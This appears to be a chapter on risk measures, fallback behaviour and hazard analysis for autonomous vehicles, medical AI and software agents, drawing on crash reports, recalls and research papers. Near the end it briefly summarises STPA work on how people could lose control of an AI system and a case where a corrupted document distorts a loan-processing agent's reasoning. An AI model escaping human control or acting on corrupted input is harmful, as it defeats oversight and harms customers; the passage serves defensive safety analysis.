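Suppose a delivery robot can either pass in front of a pedestrian or wait, and its planner generates 20 possible futures. Passing has a risk of 0 in 19 of them and a risk of 1 in the other, where it causes a collision. Waiting has a risk of 0.06 in every future because the robot partly blocks the corridor. Passing has a slightly lower average risk, at 0.05. But in the worst 10% of futures, passing has an average risk of 0.5, compared with 0.06 for waiting, so a robot designed to limit risk in the worst cases would wait.

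CVaR accounts for rare dangerous futures only if the planner generates them. If the true chance of a collision is 5%, there is about a 36% chance that none of the 20 futures will include one, and passing will then look harmless. Generating more futures reduces this chance, but it takes time and cannot correct a poor model of how pedestrians move.

*Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) compared three risk measures for a surface vessel that follows an underwater vehicle: expected economic loss, the risk to an individual, and the probability of a hazardous event. The choice of measure influenced the vessel's planned path, both in simulations and in trials in the Trondheimsfjord. The study did not include conditional value at risk (CVaR), so it does not show whether CVaR would have led to safer paths.

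*A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025) argues that a useful measure has to cover both immediate and long-term risk and account for uncertainty. By that standard, the ship planner's limit is incomplete because it covers only the risk at each point.

### A car that cuts in

A car has much less time to recalculate its risk than a ship. Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, studied what happens when another car moves into the lane just ahead. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which links copies of a network for successive moments so that it can use the other car's recent movement as well as its current position. It updates every 100 milliseconds.

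The network uses the other car's sideways speed and distance to estimate the probability of a lane change. In the published formula, the factor for sideways speed is 0.27 when the other car drifts towards the lane at 0.2 metres per second and 0.84 at 0.5 metres per second. The network also checks the gap and the time left before a collision, so that the automated car can brake before the other car finishes changing lanes.

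Talluri and colleagues compared the network with four other models in a simulator:

| Model | Crashes at 70–130 km/h | Crashes at 10–60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| Model based on UN Regulation 157 | 20.4% | 14.1% |
| Human driver model | 25.3% | 23.4% |

The crash rates are high because the scenarios include extreme cases, such as a car at 10 km/h moving in front of one at 110 km/h. At high speed, the network had far fewer crashes than the human driver model it was meant to improve, but only slightly fewer than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. At low speed, two of the other models did better than the network.

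The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. The network's overall crash rate is 9.2%, but a breakdown by speed gives rates of only 3% to 6% between 70 and 130 km/h. The network has a clear advantage over the human driver model in both sets of figures.

The comparison also counts every crash equally, regardless of impact speed. Because the simulator tests only cut-ins, the crash rates do not show how often the car would brake for a neighbouring car that drifts sideways but stays in its lane.

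## When the fallback action creates a new hazard

A ship's planner may reject every available route as too risky, and a driverless car may be too unsure of what is ahead to carry on. Either machine still has to do something. The usual choices are to slow down, stop, leave the road or ask a person for help. Engineers call such a response a fallback. A fallback is a mitigating action, but it can also cause harm:

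| Fallback | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Slow down | A vehicle behind runs into the machine, or the machine still reaches the danger too fast |
| Stop at once | The machine blocks an ambulance, or somebody walking close behind falls over it |
| Pull over | The machine moves into a space it has not checked |
| Ask a person | The answer comes too late or is wrong |

### The minimal risk condition

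The minimal risk condition is the stable state, often a stop, that a system should reach when it cannot safely continue. For a driverless car, this could mean parking at the kerb with its hazard lights on. "Minimal" refers to the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. A car that loses its steering on a motorway may have to stop in its lane because driving on would be worse, even though another vehicle could hit it there.

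In the University of York's SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to define a minimum risk strategy, which determines how a system responds when it leaves its operational domain, and to produce evidence that the system follows it. The best strategy is often to return to the domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again, for example, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs another strategy. Some strategies combine several behaviours. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and wait for commands.

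The system also has to recognise that it has left the domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways and meets a diversion onto a minor road. They ask developers to consider what happens if the car recognises the boundary too early, too late, or not at all, or detects a boundary that is not there.

The guidance also requires developers to record which risks each group of people is willing to accept. Engineers usually choose the fallback, but it may injure passengers and other road users.

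A machine may also need a fallback inside its domain. In the following three cases, the vehicles were on roads their makers had approved for them.

### Tempe: a delayed response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software registered:

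| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
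| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the software never identified her as crossing the road.

When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for a way around it. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, a collision was unavoidable within Uber's braking limits. In that case the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car only gradually, and the car hit the woman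 at 39 mph.

The delay was dangerous, but the speeds in the report suggest removing it would not have been enough. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

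A correct prediction would have made a bigger difference. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within both of Uber's limits.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment had contributed, and that the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it, so the design relied on the operator when the software did not brake. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if that only makes the impact less severe.

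### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her while trying to pull over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over.

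Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* also reports that the car moved forward at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little need to move, but it failed to recognise its position. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track her.

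Pulling over is sensible after a light knock from the side, because it takes the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. A hazard analysis of the fallback would have had to cover the case where the car is wrong about the type of collision. One possible mitigation is a rule that keeps the car still after any impact if a pedestrian it was tracking nearby has disappeared. This rule would not depend on classifying the impact correctly, though it would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily.

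Remote staff could not have prevented the car from starting to move. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time they received a three-second video of the incident.

In a more recent crash, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a remote agent first called 911 and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

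### The power cut: a fallback that many cars need at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent before it goes, and waits until somebody answers. This is called remote assistance because the agent gives the car information or advice but does not drive it.

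Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

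Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself.

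The SFCTA reports that staff still had to retrieve stopped cars at least 63 times. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Stopping to ask a remote assistant for help is a cautious choice for one car at a dark traffic signal, but it causes trouble when hundreds of cars do it for the same reason. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants but would not tell the city its ratio of assistants to cars, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 800 cars and 20 assistants on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can then answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks about once every 40 minutes on an ordinary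 day, they receive about 20 requests a minute, so a car rarely waits much longer than 30 seconds.

During a power cut, each car drives for only ten minutes before it needs help again. The agents still answer 40 requests a minute, so they take 20 minutes to help all 800 cars. Each car therefore spends ten minutes driving and ten minutes waiting, and about 400 cars are standing still at any time. The cars need help four times as often as usual, but they wait 20 times as long for it. Doubling the number of agents or halving the number of requests would cut the wait to about a minute.

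An analysis of a single car would miss this because it would treat the delay as a fixed property of the service. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but something else could still trigger requests across the fleet, so engineers also need to decide what a car should do when nobody answers. For example, it could move to the kerb after a minute if the way is clear.

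Vehicles in other fleets can also fail at the same time. The Next Web (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China.

### How quickly a person can take over

A person inside the vehicle still needs time to understand the situation, even without the delay of a video link. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 45 mph, a car travels about 700 metres in that time. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel much sooner, so a short reaction time does not show that a driver is in full control.

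The figure applies to a handover, and someone already watching the road may respond faster. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Her inattention was also a predictable result of the job. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to manage this risk. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators.

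Hawkins and colleagues describe several other ways a handover can go wrong. People who seldom take control lose practice, and they usually have to take over in difficult conditions. If they do not understand what the machine is doing, they may override it when it is behaving safely. It can also be unclear who is in control. A ship that hands over to its crew whenever a channel gets too narrow might do so many times on one voyage, and each handover could cause confusion.

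A remote agent can also give a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car had already stopped, so it would have been safer without the agent's answer.

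### Recalls over conflicting safety rules

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for a different reason. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The new software gives priority to staying stopped.

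Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The Austin incident shows that later incidents can have another immediate cause, so they do not by themselves prove that the correction failed.

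A similar conflict arose on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars on freeways near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

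*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

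In each of these conflicts, a rule that makes sense by itself led to danger when it took priority over another. Engineers have to decide which rule takes priority when two apply at once, as they do with the factory robot's competing responses.

Slowing down can also be too weak a response. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, reduced its speed and drove into a flooded section it could not cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood.

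### When to trigger the fallback

Engineers also have to set the level of uncertainty at which the machine switches to its fallback. Lowering this threshold catches more real dangers but causes more needless stops.

Suppose a fleet of shuttles meets 100,000 doubtful situations in a year, of which 100 are really dangerous. Missing a danger costs £1,000 on average, because most of these situations end without an injury. The total cost is then

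needless stops × cost per stop + missed dangers × £1,000

The best trigger depends on what a needless stop costs:

| Trigger | Needless stops | Missed dangers | Total at £0.50 per stop | Total at £5 per stop | Total at £50 per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 1 | £3,500 | £26,000 | £251,000 |
| Medium | 500 | 5 | £5,250 | £7,500 | £30,000 |
| High | 50 | 20 | £20,025 | £20,250 | £22,500 |

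In a quiet car park, a stop might cost only 50 pence in lost time, so the low trigger has the lowest total cost. On a busy road, where a following car might run into the shuttle, a stop might cost £5, and the medium trigger is best. If the shuttles are likely to block ambulances, a stop might cost £50, and the high trigger is best. A trigger that suits an ordinary day can therefore be too low during a power cut, when stopped shuttles are more likely to block ambulances.

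The high trigger also misses 20 dangers instead of one, which may be unacceptable whatever the total cost. Engineers can set a limit on missed dangers and then choose the cheapest trigger that meets it. If the limit were five, they would have to use the medium trigger even at £50 per stop, and look for ways to make the stops less harmful.

A shuttle could also have more than one trigger, slowing down gently at a low level of uncertainty and stopping only at a higher one. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping and gives the sensors more time to resolve the uncertainty. Uber's software took an extra second to check for a false alarm, and the car covered about 19 metres in that time. Moderate braking during the check would have shortened that distance without the violent manoeuvres that Uber wanted to avoid.

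If uncertainty stays close to the level that triggers the fallback, the system may keep switching between normal operation and its fallback. Hawkins and colleagues suggest keeping the system in its "outside the domain" state for a minimum time and building a margin into the limit. In their example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h uses 12 km/h as its limit. Its designers could also have it resume only when the wind has dropped below, say, 9 km/h, so that a wind varying between 11 and 13 km/h would ground it once instead of every few minutes.

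## Applying hazard analysis to components that learn

Engineers developed FMEA and HAZOP for machines whose designers could say what every part should do. The software that detects pedestrians for a driverless shuttle, or recommends a drug dose in a hospital, often learns its behaviour from data instead. An analyst can still write "misses a pedestrian" in a hazard table, but will find it much harder to explain why the software would miss one and what would prevent it.

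### Why a learned detector is hard to analyse

The designers of the shuttle's pedestrian detector cannot write down which patterns of pixels make a person. Instead, they train a network to reproduce the boxes that people have drawn around each pedestrian in a set of images. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these training examples take the place of a written specification.

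A pedestrian detector's training images serve as its specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can photograph every person in every pose, light and kind of weather. Engineers have to assume that the detector will respond sensibly to cases the images don't cover. If the images show people with umbrellas by day and people without umbrellas at night, the detector ought to recognise a person with an umbrella at night, but nothing guarantees that it will. This makes it hard to apply HAZOP, which looks for departures from the designers' intentions. An analyst can state the intention as "detect every pedestrian", but the software contains no rule to compare it with.

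A learned detector also makes errors when no part is broken. The same network that finds 98 of 100 pedestrians misses the other two, and it may find those two in the next image. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best for parts that fail in known ways, which engineers can then replace, duplicate or test while the machine is running. A self-test would find no fault in this network, and a second copy would miss the same pedestrians.

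The errors often come from the data and the training. The training images may leave out part of the operational domain, or the people who labelled them may have missed an object. The network may also have learned a misleading shortcut. The National Academies mention software for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained mostly on people at crossings could learn to rely on the painted stripes and miss someone who crosses elsewhere. An engineer would not find the cause by inspecting the camera, the computer and the program code.

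Training can also sacrifice rare cases to do better on common ones, because it usually minimises the average error. Suppose the training images contain 10,000 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users, and engineers compare two versions of the detector:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People on foot missed | 100 | 250 |
| Wheelchair users missed | 100 | 10 |
| Total misses | 200 | 260 |
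| Total if each missed wheelchair user counts as ten | 1,100 | 350 |

If training counts every missed person equally, it can favour a version of the system that misses every wheelchair user, as long as it misses fewer people overall. Engineers can correct this by penalising some errors more heavily, which the National Academies suggest for scenarios where an error could do more harm. Hazard analysis is one way to identify those errors.

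### Distribution shift

According to the National Academies, one main reason that the data a component receives in use can differ from its training data is that the training data do not cover the whole operational domain. For instance, they may contain no images of fog. Another main reason is that some of the training data come from a simulator. Having real children run in front of a shuttle would be dangerous, so engineers train the component on simulated children, who may look and move differently.

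The remaining reason is that rare cases become common. Version A misses about 2% of the people in its training images. If the shuttle moves to a route past a hospital where a fifth of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the share it misses becomes

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

The detector has not changed, and its training data included wheelchair users. Medical software has a similar problem when developers train it on patients at a university hospital and another hospital uses it on a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

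One mitigation is for the shuttle to slow down or stop when it detects unfamiliar conditions, but the software that recognises fog or an unfamiliar object is often a learned component too, and makes its own errors. A network tends to learn only the features that its task requires. To tell pedestrians from cars and lampposts, it may need little more than an upright human outline. It could then fail to distinguish a person lying in the road from ordinary tarmac, and the shuttle would get no warning.

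Engineers can test such a warning system by leaving some types of object out of the training data and checking whether the system flags them as new. The result is reliable only if those objects resemble the surprises the shuttle will meet, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before release.

### Guide words for detection errors

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) of the University of York adapt HAZOP for learned detectors. They focus on the point where the detection software passes its picture of the surroundings to the decision software, which has no other picture to check it against. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for the result when that picture differs from reality enough to matter.

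An earlier version of HAZOP for software assumed that the data were simple, such as a single number. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid returned to the original eleven guide words. They dropped "before" and "after", which concern the order of events, and added "intermittent". These are seven of the resulting ten, applied to the shuttle:

| Guide word | Error | What the shuttle might do |
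|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a pedestrian at the kerb | Keep its speed |
| More | Counts reflections in a glass building as people | Brake for nobody |
| Other than | Classifies a pedestrian as a post | Expect her to stay where she is |
| Reverse | Registers somebody walking towards the road as walking away | Fail to slow down |
| Early | Reports a distant pedestrian long before it matters | Slow down needlessly |
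| Late | Reports a pedestrian who is already too close | Brake too late |
| Intermittent | Detects a pedestrian in some images but not in others | Alternate between braking and accelerating |

The Uber crash in Tempe involved both "late" and "intermittent" errors, and it shows why an analyst needs to know what the rest of the vehicle does with a detection. The changes in how the software classified the woman would have mattered less if it had not discarded her earlier positions each time. In another of the paper's examples, a detector at a crossing missed several partly hidden pedestrians but found the one most at risk, so Molloy and McDermid consider the behaviour arguably safe.

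The analyst applies the guide words to a specific scenario, defined by the type of road, the conditions, and what counts as success or failure. For each error, the analyst records the hazard, its consequences and causes, and any requirement that would reduce the risk.

The method helps a team list systematically what a detector can get wrong, but it is less helpful for finding out why. In the published tables for a lane-keeping function, the causes include a faulty camera, bad weather and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". An incorrect interpretation could come from missing training images, bad labels or a learned shortcut, and each needs a different remedy. Molloy and McDermid expect the requirements to cover the choice of training data and how training counts errors, but their guide words do not show an analyst how to trace a missed pedestrian to a gap in the data.

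### Adding the training process to STPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, about a third of them on road vehicles. Only two papers included the development process in their control structures, and the rest covered only the system in operation. None modelled the inside of the learned component, so the pedestrian detector would have been a single box in their diagrams.

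DeepSTPA extends the hazard analysis method STPA by adding the stages of development to the control structure, so that data preparation, training and evaluation become processes that developers control. An unsafe control action can then be a developer's mistake, such as leaving a group of people out of the training images. DeepSTPA also divides the neural network into its layers and treats the signals between them as commands.

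Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward or penalty for the results. If the car failed to brake for a pedestrian, an STPA of the car in operation would find that the learned component did not give the command. DeepSTPA also examines the development process, where developers may have written a reward function that left out something the system should do, and the network's layers, where the settings may discard too much detail from the input.

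Qi and colleagues, who invented DeepSTPA, compared it with ordinary STPA, using Sun, Li and Zio's analysis of emergency braking as the baseline. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive at identifying hazards and causes, and STPA as only partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They did not count hazards or use an independent team.

Some of the results are also too general to be useful. The analysis produced four requirements for one fault inside the network. Two of them, balancing new actions against known good ones and reusing stored experience in training, are already part of the standard learning algorithm. The other two call for more varied training data and more informative rewards, without specifying how much would be enough. Analysing the development process looks more useful than analysing layers, because a team can check whether a reward function penalises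 every kind of collision, but would find it much harder to tell from a diagram whether a layer discards too much detail.

### PHASE: three systems and a few changes

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, came to a more optimistic conclusion about STPA. They applied it to three very different systems:

| System | Type of learning | One unsafe action they found |
|---|---|---|
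| Early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies | Linear regression | The data team includes a variable that reveals whether doctors already suspect sepsis |
| Insulin pump that sets its own dose | Reinforcement learning | The pump does not release enough insulin |
| Image generator for planning videos | Generative model | Developers set the threshold of a safety filter badly |

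The unsafe action in the first row is easy to overlook. Software that uses signs of the doctors' suspicion could score well on old records, because the doctors were often right. But it would be of little use as an early warning, because it would raise the alarm only after a doctor was already worried.

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA needed only "a few adaptations", which they published as a guideline called PHASE. The analyst considers a wider range of losses, such as lost privacy or creativity, and chooses which part of the system's development or use to examine. For each of the three systems, the researchers drew three control diagrams, whose controllers included data teams, developers, doctors and software. A common problem was that the people who trained a model could not give feedback to those who had collected the data.

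Modest changes were enough, despite the difficulties with learned components, because PHASE mostly analyses the people and processes around the model. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose the data and the network's design but do not control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it. This limits what an analyst can achieve by analysing the model alone.

For the pedestrian detector, PHASE could reveal that nobody had asked the data team for images of wheelchair users, or that reports of missed pedestrians never reached the people who label images. It would not reveal that the network relies on painted stripes. Engineers would have to test for that, for example by editing the stripes out of the images and checking whether the detector still finds the pedestrians.

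The study shows that analysts can carry out the steps of STPA on learned components, but not that they will find most of the hazards. One researcher did most of the analysis, with checks by experts and co-authors, and the study did not compare the results with those of a second method. None of the three case studies included a software agent that plans and carries out tasks by itself.

### The AI Clinician: from hazards to penalties

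In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used a list of hazards to retrain the AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends treatment for adults with sepsis in intensive care. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

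There is no expert consensus on the right doses, so the researchers looked for decisions that were clearly dangerous. From expert opinion and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous scenarios and counted how often human clinicians had made those decisions:

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
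| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward function for each of these decisions and retrained the software. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 points was enough to change its recommendations. Across 984,269 decision points, the numbers of hazardous decisions were:

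| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained software still recommended nearly 19,000 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians had made but only about 6% fewer than the original version. A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it, so the software still recommends the decision when the predicted benefit outweighs the penalty. A separate program that blocked the four kinds of decision would have reduced the number to zero. It would also have blocked them for patients who needed them, such as some people with brain injuries, whose doctors may deliberately keep their blood pressure high.

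The definitions of the hazards are also uncertain. Doctors do not agree on an exact threshold for low blood pressure, and the clinicians who left it untreated may have had good reasons. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left it untreated more often when the patient was otherwise relatively well. If many of those decisions were correct, the penalty partly trained the software to treat people who did not need treatment.

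The counts come from the records used for training, so they are weak evidence about new patients. The researchers also used those records to estimate the overall value of each set of decisions, based on survival. The estimate for the software fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Part of the fall is because the new score includes the penalties. The clinicians never received the software's advice, so both of its values are estimates of what would have happened if they had followed it.

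*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a later experiment that examined how doctors use the software's advice in 24 patient scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, concludes that most of the evidence still comes from past records. It describes decision support as appropriate for now but calls for stronger evidence before software treats patients unsupervised.

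The study is still a useful example for other systems because each penalty has a documented reason. Engineers could do the same for the pedestrian detector by turning the hazard "misses a wheelchair user near the road" into a larger training penalty, then counting those misses separately on new images.

### General-purpose models and software agents

The AI Clinician has one task and two kinds of drug to choose from. A general-purpose language model may write code and answer medical questions, among many other tasks, so its developers cannot list every situation in which people will use it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that leading developers described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for identifying hazards, and that STPA could find causes that such unstructured work may miss.

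*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to look for ways people could lose control of an AI system. It provides a set of prompts for each part of a control loop: the controller, its picture of the situation, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators that connect them. An AI system can be the controller in one loop and the controlled process in another. For example, an agent that approves payments controls an account, while a manager controls the agent.

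The prompts cover a single, fairly simple loop during operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and systems with nobody clearly in charge. Control diagrams are also hardest to draw for these cases.

STPA does not quantify the remaining risk. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that does. The analyst first describes how a failure could spread through seven layers, which include data, computation, timing and the outside environment. In one example, a bank uses a software agent to process loan documents. A corrupted document enters the agent's data and distorts its reasoning, and human review comes too late to keep the error from affecting the bank's dealings with the customer.

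The framework then gives this path a risk score:

risk = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how feasible it is to exploit. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how much the failure amplifies the harm as it spreads. K is the effectiveness of the safety measures, calculated as

K = P(catastrophe with baseline measures) / P(catastrophe with the chosen measures)

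Both probabilities come from a model in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. For the bank's agent, the chosen measures give a 22.3% chance of catastrophe within the period studied, and K is 1.339. The chance with the baseline measures is therefore about 29.9%. The severity is 900,000 and the amplification is 1.25. The published score implies that the other three factors multiply to about 1.15, which gives

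risk = (1.15 × 900,000 × 1.25) / 1.339 ≈ 966,000

A separate penalty for unobservable failures is negligible here because the period lasts only 0.75 seconds, which is very short for a loan application.

Karim and colleagues calculated the scores from assumed default values, and they list replacing "expert-assigned values" with measured ones as future work. They warn that the scores do not correspond to money or physical harm and recommend using them only for comparisons, but even the comparisons depend heavily on the assumptions. The score for their other example, a warehouse robot, is 2.65 times as high as the bank agent's, and its severity multiplied by its amplification is 2.64 times as high. The differences in the other factors almost cancel out, so the ranking mostly reflects how bad the researchers assumed each outcome would be. They also ran 5,000 simulations of each case, which gave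 similar average scores, but the simulations used the same kind of assumed inputs.

The definition of K has another weakness. A measure that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% has the same K as one that reduces it from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the other factors are the same, both systems get the same score, although one is a hundred times more likely to fail. The analyst has to account for that difference in F, Rᵢ and E, none of which the model of states calculates.

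The framework is probably most useful for comparing safety measures on a single path, because the assumed severity is then the same for each measure. Weakening problem detection raised the bank agent's score more than weakening response or recovery did. A bank could use this result to decide which measure to examine first, if it had measured how often its own staff and software detect such errors. The framework follows one path at a time and does not yet cover several agents whose safety measures overlap.

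### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes so much time that many software teams never attempt it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the language model GPT-4o to speed up an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. The model helped identify 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 losses they could suffer and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged similar hazards into a list of 50, with a person deciding how detailed the list should be.

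The researchers say they would not have thought of some of these hazards otherwise, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safety measures for each hazard. Hong and colleagues still had to choose which hazards to work on, and they developed measures for three others: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users being unable to withdraw consent. A long list is useful only if somebody ranks the hazards by the harm they could cause. The example shows that the method is fast and cheap, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 hazards were realistic or how many the model missed.

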